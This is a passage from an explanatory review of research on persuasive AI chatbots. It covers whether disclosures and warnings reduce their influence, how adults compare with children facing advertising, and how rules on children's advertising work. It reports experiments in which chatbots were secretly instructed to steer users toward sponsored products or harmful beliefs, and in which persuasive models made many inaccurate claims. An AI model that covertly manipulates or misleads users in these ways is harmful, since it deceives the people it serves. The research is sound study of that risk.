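They also chose policies on which a similar chatbot had been persuasive in earlier research, because a disclosure can't reduce an effect that doesn't exist. The disclosure reduced persuasion by 7.6 points in the more persuadable half of the 60 policies and by 6.2 points in the less persuadable half. They report that it worked in the expected direction for all 60 policies, but this is weak evidence that the effect was consistent. Each policy had only about 25 participants across three groups, so the researchers used a method that pulls each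 policy's estimate toward the overall average. Such estimates can all point the same way even if the effect differs considerably from policy to policy.

Several conditions of the experiment made the notice more likely to work. Participants had to keep it open for at least 10 seconds, saw it only once, and gave their opinion right after the chat. Someone who sees a similar notice every day may stop reading it. But participants also had to complete two rounds of conversation, which made the notice less useful to them. In real life, some people would close the window as soon as they read that a chatbot had instructions to change their mind, and that would fully protect them from its persuasion.

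Participants may also have been reluctant to admit that they had changed their minds, because they would look gullible if their opinions shifted a lot after a card had told them of an attempt at persuasion. If so, the reported opinions would exaggerate how much the disclosure helped.

Even if the reduction is real, it isn't clear that it helped people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used AI models to check the 12,681 factual claims they found in the conversations, and rated almost 96 percent as accurate. Any reduction therefore means that people gave less weight to arguments made up mostly of accurate claims. That would be sensible if the chatbot left out equally good evidence for the other side, which its instructions encouraged. But the card would have reduced the chatbot's influence just as much if the chatbot had been arguing for the better policy.

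The researchers could quote the chatbot's instructions because they had set it up themselves. A campaign that had to publish its own purpose could describe it as "informing voters about tax reform", and users couldn't check. The campaign would have a reason to use such a description, because participants who saw the honest version found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favored stronger penalties for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

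### A warning that needs no help from the deployer

A general warning about chatbots would not depend on deployers being honest, because a school, a browser or a public agency could give it without knowing anything about a particular chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. The warning stated that chatbots make honest mistakes but "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". It added that people can prompt chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and that chatbots may emphasize one side of an issue.

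In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with 1,992 people. It argued against each person's initial position, or in a random direction if that position was near the middle of the scale. The warning reduced GPT-4.1's influence by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 2.9). The scale averaged four opinion questions and a decision about which of two organizations should get a $100 donation.

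In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, made by Elon Musk's AI company. Some saw the general warning, and others saw the same warning plus a statement of which side the chatbot had been told to argue for. The general warning reduced the chatbot's influence by 3.2 points and the specific one reduced it by 3.5, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.86).

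This result suggests that an intent disclosure mainly needs to tell people that a chatbot may have a motive and may be selective. They seem able to work out the direction once it starts arguing. But each estimate has a margin of error of more than 3 points, and Orchinik and Rand did not run an equivalence test on the two warnings, so naming the direction could still help somewhat.

Across both experiments combined, the researchers estimate that warnings reduced the change in opinions by 48 percent, with an interval from 37 to 60 percent. That is close to the effect of the much longer card in Britain. The estimate may be less certain than the interval suggests. Warnings reduced the change by an average of 2.06 points, only about a quarter of the 8.42-point average change among people who saw no warning. Dividing these averages isn't a proper estimate, because they weight the experiments and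 topics differently, but the result does show that the 48 percent figure depends on how the researchers combine the results.

Trust in generative AI fell 0.8 points more on a 100-point scale among people who saw a warning than among those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. A single warning apparently didn't make people less trusting of AI in general.

Another kind of warning did lower people's trust, and it also reduced the influence of a chatbot arguing for what most experts believe. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT had instructions to persuade them of the view that most academic economists hold, without deceiving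 them. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

The strongest version of the warning reduced the correction of misconceptions by 28 percent (16 to 40 percent), and a milder one without the photograph reduced it by 23 percent. Participants who saw the strongest version wrote and argued more. The researchers had used only true facts and authentic photographs, yet the warning left people with more misconceptions than they would have had without it. A political party could use such warnings to protect its supporters from good arguments.

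DiGiuseppe and Robison also tried an even-handed notice that AI systems may still be biased and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not as definitive sources of truth. It reduced persuasion significantly less than either partisan warning. The notice resembles Orchinik and Rand's general warning in length and tone, but it mentions a flaw that developers are trying to fix, whereas theirs mentions a motive. Similarly, in Campbell and Kirmani's experiments with flattering salespeople, busy customers grew suspicious when something brought motives to mind. The two chatbot studies used different topics and models, so only an experiment that tests both wordings could confirm that mentioning a motive explains the difference.

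### Pointing out tactics during the conversation

All these notices come before the conversation, when people don't yet know what the chatbot will say. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that comments on a chatbot's messages as they arrive. Their 488 American participants asked a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for advice on a subject such as managing money, and it secretly tried to steer them toward a harmful belief or decision.

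About half the participants saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply warning that it could be manipulative. After that, a small tag labeled each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants who clicked on a reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, how it might influence them, and the hidden aim it might serve.

Belief in the harmful claim rose by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without the interface and by 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78 percent. This is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, even though the chatbot had argued for the claim in three replies before the notice appeared.

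Before writing each reply, the chatbot recorded which tactic and aim it was going to use, and the interface displayed this plan, which a real interface would not have. When the researchers had an AI model identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with the two human judges hardly more often than by chance, and the judges agreed with each other only moderately. A deployer with something to hide would not supply the plan, so for now this protection depends even more on the deployer's honesty than a card does.

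The chatbot also had instructions to back off when a participant resisted. People who saw the tags may have resisted sooner and then faced less manipulation, so part of the reduction may have come from the chatbot backing off. A chatbot that persisted might have kept more of its influence.

Most people who knew about the manipulation didn't confront the chatbot about it. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from participants who had the interface, including messages written before the notice appeared. About 40 percent contained no resistance. In 28 percent, people argued with the content, and in fewer than 5 percent they challenged the chatbot's motives, for example by asking "are you trying to manipulate me". Someone who knows an adviser is biased can quietly ignore the advice, so counting objections would underestimate how many people a notice protects.

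### Why the "Sponsored" label did less

The forewarning and "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues had little effect. They can be compared with the notices in the opinion experiments by calculating the share of the chatbot's influence that each notice removed.

Without labels, 61.2 percent of readers chose a sponsored book, about 41 points more than the 20 percent expected by chance. Labels reduced this excess by 5.7 points, or 14 percent. The published standard errors give a rough interval for the labels' effect, from a reduction of 12.5 points to an increase of about 1 point. This interval leaves out the researchers' correction for making ten comparisons. By this estimate, the labels removed at most about 30 percent of the influence.

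| Notice | Experiment | Share of influence removed | Rough 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label on a written message | Gallegos and colleagues | None | Up to 18% |
| AI-identity disclosure in a chat | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None | Up to 19% |
| Forewarning and "Sponsored" labels | Salvi and colleagues | 14% | Up to 30% |
| Warning of bias toward the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% | 16% to 40% |
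| General warning about motives | Orchinik and Rand | 46% | 33% to 58% |
| Intent disclosure | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 54% | 35% to 73% |
| Tags and explanations during the chat | Smith and colleagues | 78% | 52% to 100% |

Most of these ranges are slightly too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the chatbot's influence on people who saw no notice. If the baseline is Salvi's neutral chatbot instead of random choice, the labels removed an estimated 17 percent of the influence, and at most 36 percent.

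Low statistical power can't explain the difference between the "Sponsored" labels and the intent disclosure. If the labels had removed half of the chatbot's influence, the reduction would have been about 20 points, twice what Salvi and colleagues designed their study to detect. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference, because the gap between 14 and 54 percent is about three times its standard error.

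The wording is a more plausible reason. The bookshop's notices gave readers no reason to doubt what the chatbot said about the unsponsored books, where much of the steering took place, whereas the successful notices in the opinion experiments applied to everything the chatbot said. Orchinik and Rand's general warning mentioned one-sided information, and it removed about three times as large a share as the bookshop's notices did.

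But the labels in the bookshop did make people more aware of the chatbot's bias. The share who reported bias rose from 22.3 to 39.9 percent, a standardized difference of about 0.46 under a common conversion for yes-or-no answers. The intent disclosure raised persuasion knowledge by about 0.39 standard deviations compared with no notice. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the questions differed, but they suggest that the bookshop's labels raised awareness about as much as the intent disclosure did, and that shoppers made less use of that awareness.

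This could be because choices differ from opinions. Suppose a reader would rate the sponsored novel 5 out of 10 and the best alternative 6, and the chatbot's pitch raises the sponsored novel to 9. If a label halves the effect of the pitch, the reader rates the novel 7 and still chooses it. A researcher measuring opinions would find that the label halved the chatbot's influence, but sales would not change. A reader who distrusts the pitch also has no earlier choice to go back to, whereas a voter who distrusts an argument about taxes can return to their earlier view. The meta-analysis of sponsorship labels by Eisend and colleagues is consistent with this explanation: labels slightly lowered people's opinion of a brand but had almost no effect on their intention to buy it.

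Smith and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. Their interface reduced people's intention to act on the chatbot's advice by 0.52 standard deviations, about as much as it reduced the change in their beliefs (0.50). However, stating an intention doesn't commit anyone to acting on it, and those participants were deciding whether to follow advice at all rather than choosing one of five options.

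Differences in stakes probably explain little, because the bookshop readers and the British participants both had little at stake. Nothing depended on the British participants' answers, and on average they rated the importance of their assigned policy at about 43 out of 100.

Readers in the bookshop expected to receive the book they chose, so their choices are harder to dismiss as a wish to look independent. If people in the opinion experiments underreported how much their opinions had changed, the true gap between the notices is smaller than the table suggests. Orchinik and Rand's donation decision guards against this somewhat, but they averaged it with four ordinary questions.

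An experiment with an intent disclosure in the bookshop would separate the effect of the wording from the difference between choices and opinions. The notice could state that the chatbot has instructions to sell one book and may make the others sound worse than they are. A similar notice in the shoe shop would give the buyer a reason to doubt the remark that another pair's sizing is inconsistent, but the buyer would still have to find out from someone else whether it was true.

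## Whether adults using chatbots are in a child's position

Young children lack the concept of persuasive intent, and they often fail to notice cues to it, recall what they know about it, or act on that knowledge. Adults who talk to a persuasive chatbot could share some of these limitations but not others. No published experiment appears to have tested children and adults with the same persuasive chatbot, so the comparison relies on separate studies.

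### Four possible resemblances

Adults differ most clearly from young children in having the concept of persuasive intent. In the Dutch survey by Rozendaal and colleagues, adults understood selling and persuasive intent better than even twelve-year-olds did. But to apply the concept to a chatbot, adults must also know that a company can give the chatbot instructions the user doesn't see, which they never needed to know for television. It is unclear how many adults know this. Tang and Shin suggest that people easily forget that companies build chatbots to make money, which implies that they once knew it.

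The general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested mentioned such instructions, and it removed nearly half of the chatbot's influence. The warning may have informed adults who had never heard of these instructions or reminded those who had, so the result doesn't show which group is larger. In either case, the warning took only a few sentences, while explaining persuasive intent to a four-year-old would take much more.

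Adults look more like children in noticing cues. Fewer than a quarter of readers in Salvi's bookshop reported bias when the chatbot promoted books without labels, and six-year-olds found about a quarter of the advertisements on Ali's web pages. The causes differ, however. Adults found every advertisement on the same web pages, so the cues were there but the six-year-olds couldn't use them. In the bookshop, a remark that a novel is slow reads the same whether or not someone has told the chatbot to sell a different one. Salvi and colleagues could see the pattern because they compared 1,207 conversations, while each reader saw only one. A single conversation must have contained some signs, since readers who reported bias mostly picked out the right books, but an expert on persuasion might well have missed them.

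Adults using chatbots most resemble children in how they recall what they know about persuasion. *From persuasive messages to tactics*, an article on De Pauw's discussion groups, concludes that children aged 9 to 11 seemed able to understand hidden tactics but did not do so spontaneously. Adults in the opinion experiments also resisted better after a notice reminded them of motives, as Roedder expected of children between about 8 and 12. But adults needed such reminders long before chatbots. Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers believed a flattering salesperson until something made them think of motives, and it would be odd to say they were in a child's position.

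Adults also have more self-control. In National Geographic's *Talking to kids about advertising*, the communication scholar Matthew Lapierre describes children who watch someone unbox a toy on video. The excitement carries over to the toy, and the children lack the "ability to override their response" and ask themselves whether they want it. Moses and Baldwin's account would predict the same. An adult can more easily put off the purchase and read reviews.

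Yet many people who noticed that Werner's shopping assistant was steering them followed it anyway. Unlike a child who grabs the cereal despite knowing better, they probably did not do so for lack of self-control. Someone who has decided to allow for a chatbot's bias still has to work out how much to allow, and most of the information they could use comes from the chatbot.

### The argument that everyone is vulnerable

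European consumer law usually judges a commercial practice by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and careful. It makes an exception for groups that are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) argues that this distinction fails online, where most if not all consumers are potentially vulnerable.

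Helberger and colleagues focus on what a digital service can do that a shop window can't. The service can record how each customer behaves, run several versions of itself at once and keep whichever sells more. It can also build a "persuasion profile", a set of estimates of which kinds of influence work best on a particular person. They wrote before ChatGPT existed, but they included chatbots and virtual assistants among the services that learn about users and adapt to them.

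Suppose a shopping app's records show that a woman buys more late at night after a long workday. The app could save its offers for those nights. She is well-informed and careful, so the law would treat her as an average consumer, but the offers would reach her when she is least careful. Helberger and colleagues call a vulnerability "dispositional" while it is only potential and "occurrent" once it materializes. On their account, the woman is dispositionally vulnerable as soon as the company holds her profile, even if the company never uses it.

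The strongest case for comparing adults with children is that a chatbot company may know far more than its users about how to influence them. This argument doesn't require adults to be ignorant or confused. Advertising to a six-year-old seems unfair partly because the advertiser knows how to influence the child and the child can do nothing about it. An adult could be in the same situation if the company's advantage in knowledge were large enough.

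Helberger and colleagues report two objections to universal ideas of vulnerability. Reich, a legal scholar, wants to distinguish vulnerability from mere weakness so that the concept doesn't expand too far. Cole argues that a concept this broad can obscure the needs of specific groups. If a child and an adult are both vulnerable, calling the child vulnerable no longer explains why the child needs more protection. Helberger and colleagues answer that everyone can be made vulnerable but not equally so, and that a user who understands technology is at lower risk than a naive one. This answer is sensible, but it implies that most adults are less vulnerable than a child.

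The argument depends partly on how much a system gains by adapting to a person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested this as part of three experiments with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. Most of the models were told to persuade them of an assigned position on one of 707 issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted 9 minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9.4 points more than the control.

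In some conversations, the model had the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts such as age, gender and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and every method of personalizing added less than one point. This is evidence against the fear that a chatbot persuades mainly by knowing its user. But Helberger and colleagues worry about a company with years of records about what a person has bought and which offers worked, which is far from nine facts and a short conversation about politics.

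Experimenting on large numbers of people helped more. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.32 points to the persuasiveness of models with downloadable weights, but only 0.63 points to that of the companies' own finished models. The method made one small, cheap model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Advertisers have long tested commercials on audiences, but they couldn't choose each sentence of a live conversation this way. These results support Helberger and colleagues' claims about constant optimization better than their claims about profiles.

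### What adults can do that children can't

Unlike someone watching a television commercial, a chatbot user can ask whether someone is paying for its recommendations, as some of Tang and colleagues' participants did. Asking is useful only if the deployer lets the chatbot answer honestly, and users can't tell whether the deployer has.

Adults can also learn from experience. Shoppers come to recognize salespeople's tactics after enough encounters, and people who use chatbots every day might come to recognize the chatbots' habits too. *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge* (Eisend and Tarrahi, 2022) combined 162 data sets from 140 papers to examine whether more marketing leads to more persuasion knowledge. People's persuasion knowledge rose with advertising spending up to a certain level, then fell.

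Practice could explain the rise. The fall is harder to explain, but people surrounded by advertising may stop paying attention to it and so stop learning from it. The result comes from comparing different studies, so settings with heavy advertising may also have differed in other ways. Exposure alone may not teach much, since Ali's Indonesian children, who had less experience of the web, did about as well as the British ones.

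The upside-down U doesn't show where chatbot users are on the curve. Advertising in chatbots is still new, so people may have a lot of easy learning ahead of them, but only about persuasion attempts they eventually recognize. People who see sponsored boxes under a chatbot's answers will soon learn what they are. But someone who chooses a book on a chatbot's biased advice and dislikes it will probably blame the author or their own taste, because nothing connects the disappointment with the instructions the chatbot was given. More spending on this kind of steering might not make people any better at noticing it.

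Much of the persuasive effect on adults also fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments. In the three on political opinions, 2,782 of the participants rated their opinions again 5 to 10 months later. The effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

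The fading of the persuasive effect helps less when people decide soon after the conversation. A campaign whose chatbot talks to voters the evening before an election needs the effect to last only a day, and a shop needs it to last only until the customer pays. People also forget good arguments, so the fading doesn't show that participants reconsidered and recognized the AI's persuasive intent.

The results for human persuaders in this research make the comparison with children seem less apt. These persuaders, who included 56 elite debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, moved opinions by 8.3 points. The AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Few people would say that an adult persuaded by an elite debater is in a child's position. If the AI's larger effect does put adults in that position, it would have to be because of how the AI persuades them.

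### When the tactic is information

Research on children's advertising mostly concerns persuasion that avoids facts, but supplying facts was the most effective strategy in the 2025 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight strategies, which included telling stories, appealing to moral values, and supplying facts and evidence. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the instruction to supply facts moved them by 10.6. Moral appeals did worse than the basic instruction, as did "deep canvassing", a political campaigning technique in which the persuader invites people to talk about their own experience.

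The researchers also counted 466,769 checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Strategies that led the models to make more claims persuaded people more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval was very wide, from 0.05 to 0.99.

An AI model with access to web search rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy was considerably lower when the most persuasive models had instructions to use facts:

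| Model | Accurate claims when told to supply facts | Accurate claims with other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The false claims don't seem to be why these models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. Models may make false claims because they run out of accurate ones when they have to produce many facts.

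Companies have since replaced these models, but the same pattern appeared with newer ones in the 2026 experiments. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, whereas elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of human length at human speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours practicing against it and studying its replies. The limits changed length, speed and the number of claims at once, so this comparison can't show which mattered. But the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words.

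Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had "lied or made things up". They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Recognizing a tactic helps most when the tactic has little to do with whether the claim is true. A car dealer's mention of a rival buyer loses its force once the customer suspects that the dealer invented the rival. Now suppose a chatbot argues with a voter about rent control and makes 25 claims, of which 62 percent are accurate. The voter realizes that the chatbot is trying to win by piling up facts, but doesn't know which 9 or 10 of the claims are false. Ignoring them all would mean throwing away mostly good information. Checking them all would take the rest of the evening and still wouldn't show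 what the chatbot had left out.

Persuasion knowledge could still correct one mistake, which is treating a chatbot's long list of reasons as evidence of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation for their results. When a person can immediately give 25 reasons for a policy, the number is some evidence that the case is strong, because that person has usually studied it. A chatbot could produce 25 reasons for the opposite policy just as quickly, so the number is almost no evidence. A voter who understands this can disregard the quantity and consider the few claims that would matter most if true.

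This might be part of why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure, which told people that the chatbot would use facts and data, removed only about half of the chatbot's influence. People may have stopped being impressed by the amount of evidence but still found some of it convincing. The experiment can't confirm this, and the remaining influence may equally have come from claims that people should have dismissed.

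Adults are in nearly the opposite position from young children here, because this kind of persuasion depends on the ability to follow an argument. A six-year-old could hardly follow a 294-word message about rent control, let alone be persuaded by it. Livingstone and Helsper predicted something similar for teenagers, who resist the appeal of a cartoon bear in an ad but can be persuaded by arguments.

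Knowledge of the subject may help a person more than knowledge of persuasion. In 2026, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. The difference is modest, and the figures measure only the AI's advantage over humans, not its whole effect. The difference fits the role of topic knowledge in the persuasion knowledge model.

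### An adviser that seems to have no interests

In Campbell and Kirmani's account, suspicion starts with the thought that someone wants something, which comes easily when dealing with a salesperson on commission. A chatbot earns no commission, so a user may reasonably conclude that it has nothing to gain, but may then wrongly assume that nobody else does either. *The robotic mentalist*, which concerns how credible people find robots, avoids this mistake by attributing manipulative intent to the company sponsoring the robot.

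Making a machine seem more human might even make people more suspicious of it. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* reports five experiments on robot salesclerks, in which human-like robots seemed less sincere when they were trying to persuade. If a human appearance makes people think of human motives, a text-only assistant may avoid suspicion because it has none. But a shop robot is visibly there to sell, so the result may not carry over to a general assistant that someone uses for recipes and cover letters.

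It is also unclear how much trust matters to persuasion. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked to one of eight chatbots about giving to charity. The chatbots were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. People found the pessimistic ones less trustworthy and less competent, and felt worse after talking to them, yet tended to donate more. But people who trusted their chatbot more were also more likely to donate. Both results can hold if pessimistic messages increase donations through sadness or guilt while reducing them somewhat through distrust. In that case, a company or regulator that measured only how much users trust a chatbot would have a poor idea of how much it influences them.

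The closest parallel between adults and children may be the "assistive" view that the speaker is there to help. The adult who assumed that Tang's chatbot mentioned Coursera because it was popular took this view. Adults are usually right to think this of chatbots, which help people with most of what they ask, whereas commercials exist to sell. A child can therefore correctly give up the assistive view of all commercials, but an adult who gave it up for chatbots would be wrong about most conversations. Adults instead have to learn which conversations are the exceptions.

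### Children who use chatbots themselves

A child talking to a persuasive chatbot may not fully understand persuasive intent, and the conversation may also offer few cues to it. Companies have reasons to put children in this situation. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, warns in *AI and Platform Companies Are Building an Unaccountable Persuasion Pipeline* (2026) that platform companies are building conversational AI into advertising and commerce, with serious risks for young people. A Digital Wellness Lab survey of nearly 3,000 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France found that they used chatbots mostly for learning. Someone who is still learning about a subject is poorly placed to spot a false or one-sided claim about it.

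Much of the research on children and chatbots is about whether children treat a chatbot as a person. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies of how people under 18 attribute human qualities to chatbots. Children described chatbots as friends, teachers or even parents. When a chatbot went silent, some said it was tired, hungry or dead. Children did this even when the chatbot had a nonhuman form, treating a talking tree and an emu as if they were alive. Jayathilake and Ma infer that conversation alone is enough to produce the effect.

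Many children nevertheless knew what they were talking to. Eight of the studies described what the reviewers call "dual consciousness", in which a child says humans programmed the chatbot and then asks its favorite color. Jayathilake and Ma interpret this as willing suspension of disbelief rather than confusion. Younger children may be less certain. In a University of Edinburgh study of 166 children aged 6 to 11, about three in ten thought a smart speaker could think for itself, and four in ten weren't sure.

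Jayathilake and Ma conclude that the youngest children have the least protection, because awareness of a chatbot's limitations appeared only in studies of older children. This is plausible, but few of the 35 studies included children under six, so the reviewers may have found no such awareness because hardly anyone had looked for it. Most studies also lasted only one or a few sessions, and most of the chatbots were educational.

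None of this shows whether children understand that a chatbot may be trying to sell them something. A child can know that humans programmed the chatbot without asking what those humans wanted. Children who think of the chatbot as a friend may trust it too much. But learning that it is "just a program" could also make a sales motive harder to recognize, because a child may conclude that a program can't want anything and is therefore neutral. Adults can make this mistake too.

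The closest study is *Children's Perspectives of Advertising with Social Robots* (DiPaola, Ostrowski and colleagues, 2022), which asked 62 children aged 9 to 12 to design rules for how home robots should advertise. The children preferred advertising in casual conversation because it would be more pleasant and more relevant to them. The researchers point out that this preference conflicts with protecting children, since the formats the children liked are among the more deceptive ones. The children knew the subject was advertising, so the study doesn't show whether they would notice a robot advertising to them.

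Other work tests whether young people can tell when a machine is wrong. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) includes a questionnaire on whether AI can give fluent but incorrect answers and whether it always checks its information. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* examines what makes students resist a social robot that argues for an incorrect solution to a math problem. A child who has learned that chatbots make mistakes might check a surprising fact, but would have no particular reason to doubt a recommendation for one brand of sneakers, because it contains no mistake.

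Nobody appears to have published a test of whether children grasp a chatbot's persuasive intent. None of the five kinds of outcome in Jayathilake and Ma's review concerns selling or persuasion. Researchers could run such a test with existing methods. Children and a group of adults could each choose a free sticker with a chatbot's help, with half of each group using a chatbot instructed to favor one design and the other half using a neutral one. The researchers could first ask an open question about why the chatbot said what it did, then ask whether it wanted them to pick a particular sticker. Comparing the answers of children who used the two chatbots would show how many were just saying yes, and comparing children's choices with adults' would show whether the children were easier to steer.

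## Rules for children's advertising and for chatbots, and which carry over

Some safeguards against advertising depend on what a person knows, such as school lessons, and others on what the person notices at the time, such as labels. Rules that restrict sellers can protect a child without relying on either, provided the sellers obey them. American children's television has had both separators between programs and ads and restrictions on sellers since the 1970s, and Quebec banned advertising to children, so there is some evidence of how well these measures work. The rules for chatbots are newer, and most only require companies to tell users something.

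### Separators and host selling

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, concluded in 1974 that children "cannot distinguish conceptually between programming and advertising". According to the FCC's *Children's Television Obligations Of Digital Television Broadcasters* (2000), the agency therefore expected television stations to put separators, known as bumpers, between children's programs and commercials. Bumpers last at least five seconds and carry a message such as "and now a word from our sponsor". The agency also expected stations to stop "host selling", in which a character or presenter sells products during or right next to their own show.

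A bumper helps only if the child notices it and knows what it means. Wilcox and colleagues report that bumpers generally don't help children recognize commercials, probably because most look and sound like the program around them. Many feature the program's characters. When a cartoon robot announces the commercial break, a four-year-old has no reason to think the cartoon is over.

The ban on host selling doesn't require the child to notice anything. *Children and Host-Selling Television Commercials* (Kunkel, 1988), the experiment with the Flintstones and Smurfs cartoons, found that host selling made commercials harder to recognize and also made them more persuasive to the seven- and eight-year-olds. The ban therefore protects children at about the age when they start to understand what commercials are for.

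Kunkel measured the effect of host selling, though, not the effect of banning it. An advertiser who can't use Fred Flintstone will use something else. Wilcox and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Miller and Busch in which commercials offering a free gift persuaded children more than commercials with characters from the surrounding program. A cereal company could obey the ban and persuade children at least as well by putting a toy in the box.

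Limits on the amount of advertising are easier to evaluate, because the FCC once removed them. In 1984 it repealed its guidelines for children's programs, and stations then showed more commercials. In 1990 Congress set new limits of 10.5 minutes an hour on weekends and 12 on weekdays. If a station runs a commercial for a toy during a show based on that toy, the whole show counts as advertising, which puts the station far over the limit.

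Stations must also certify that they complied with the limits when they renew their licenses, and keep records to prove it. In September 2024 the FCC fined the owners of more than 100 stations a total of $3,334,000. *Children's Programming Commercial Limits Violations Result in $3M Fine for Broadcasters* (2024), an article by lawyers, contrasts this with YouTube. One of the lawyers has children who love a chocolate bar that a YouTube star sells in his own videos. Selling it that way on broadcast television would bring a fine.

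The FCC extended the idea to some websites. According to its consumer guide *Children's Educational Television*, a station may not show a web address during a children's program if the site uses one of the program's characters to sell things. But this rule still applies to television stations, so it doesn't cover a child who starts out on YouTube.

### Quebec's ban

Quebec has banned most commercial advertising aimed at children under 13 since 1980. In 2011, the economists Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis used household spending records from 1984 to 1992 to estimate how the ban affected fast-food purchases.

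French-speaking children in Quebec mostly watched television from within the province, so the ban removed many of the commercials they would have seen. English-speaking children could watch stations from outside Quebec. Dhar and Baylis therefore compared French-speaking families with English-speaking ones. French speakers might like fast food less, so the economists also looked at households without children and households in neighboring Ontario, which the ban should not have affected.

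They found that the ban made the affected families 13 percent less likely to buy fast food in a given week. The reduction came from fewer families buying, not from smaller purchases. The University of Illinois News Bureau, which interviewed Baylis, estimates the reduction at 11 to 22 million fast-food meals and 2.2 to 4.4 billion calories a year. That is only 200 calories a meal, so the calorie estimate presumably allows for what the children ate instead.

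This is unusually good evidence for a safeguard because it concerns what families bought over several years, whereas most studies of labels ask children what they think a few minutes after the advertisement. But the records begin four years after the ban began, so Dhar and Baylis couldn't compare the same families before and after. If French-speaking parents in Quebec had some other reason to take their children out for hamburgers less often, and childless French speakers did not, the difference would look like an effect of the ban.

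Baylis also told the News Bureau that a simple average over all children showed no significant effect. This would be expected if many English-speaking children kept seeing the commercials, but it means the result depends on choosing the right comparison. But Ontario had some restrictions of its own, so the comparison may understate a ban's effect.

Baylis thinks the ban worked because French-speaking Quebec was an isolated media market, and doubts that a single American state could get the same result. She also points out that no television rule would stop a 10-year-old from searching for "Lucky Charms" online. A national ban on hidden promotion by chatbots could have the same weakness if people can easily use a chatbot run from another country.

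### Advice against blurring

In September 2023 the staff of the FTC, the agency that had once proposed to ban television advertising to young children, published advice on advertising that blends into children's videos, games and social media. The FTC lists five recommendations in its summary:

- Keep advertising clearly separate from entertainment and educational content.
- Explain the commercial purpose aloud and in writing at the moment the product appears.
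- Create a common icon that marks paid promotion.
- Teach children, parents and teachers how digital advertising works.
- Have platforms require creators to declare their advertising, and let parents block it.

The disclosures and the icon only work if children pay attention to them. The staff paper stresses that disclosures are unlikely to be effective for younger children, according to *FTC releases new staff perspective paper on harms to kids and teens*, a summary by the 4A's, an American association of advertising agencies. The experiments with labels and pictograms for minors mostly suggest the same. The first recommendation looks the most promising for small children because it changes the advertisement instead of adding something for them to notice.

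Disclosures can also fail, and can even mislead, when children don't understand the words. Wilcox and colleagues report that fewer than one in four children from kindergarten to second grade understood "some assembly required" in a toy commercial. The wording "you have to put it together" more than doubled that share. Cereal commercials often describe the product as "part of a balanced breakfast", but most children under 7 didn't know what a balanced breakfast was, and many concluded that the cereal was enough by itself.

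The FTC's staff also rejected the argument that parents should handle the problem. They wrote that even parents who could "magically monitor" most of what their children do online could hardly keep up with changes in the technology. The staff's advice isn't binding, though the FTC can act against blurred advertising that is unfair or deceptive.

### What European law requires of chatbots

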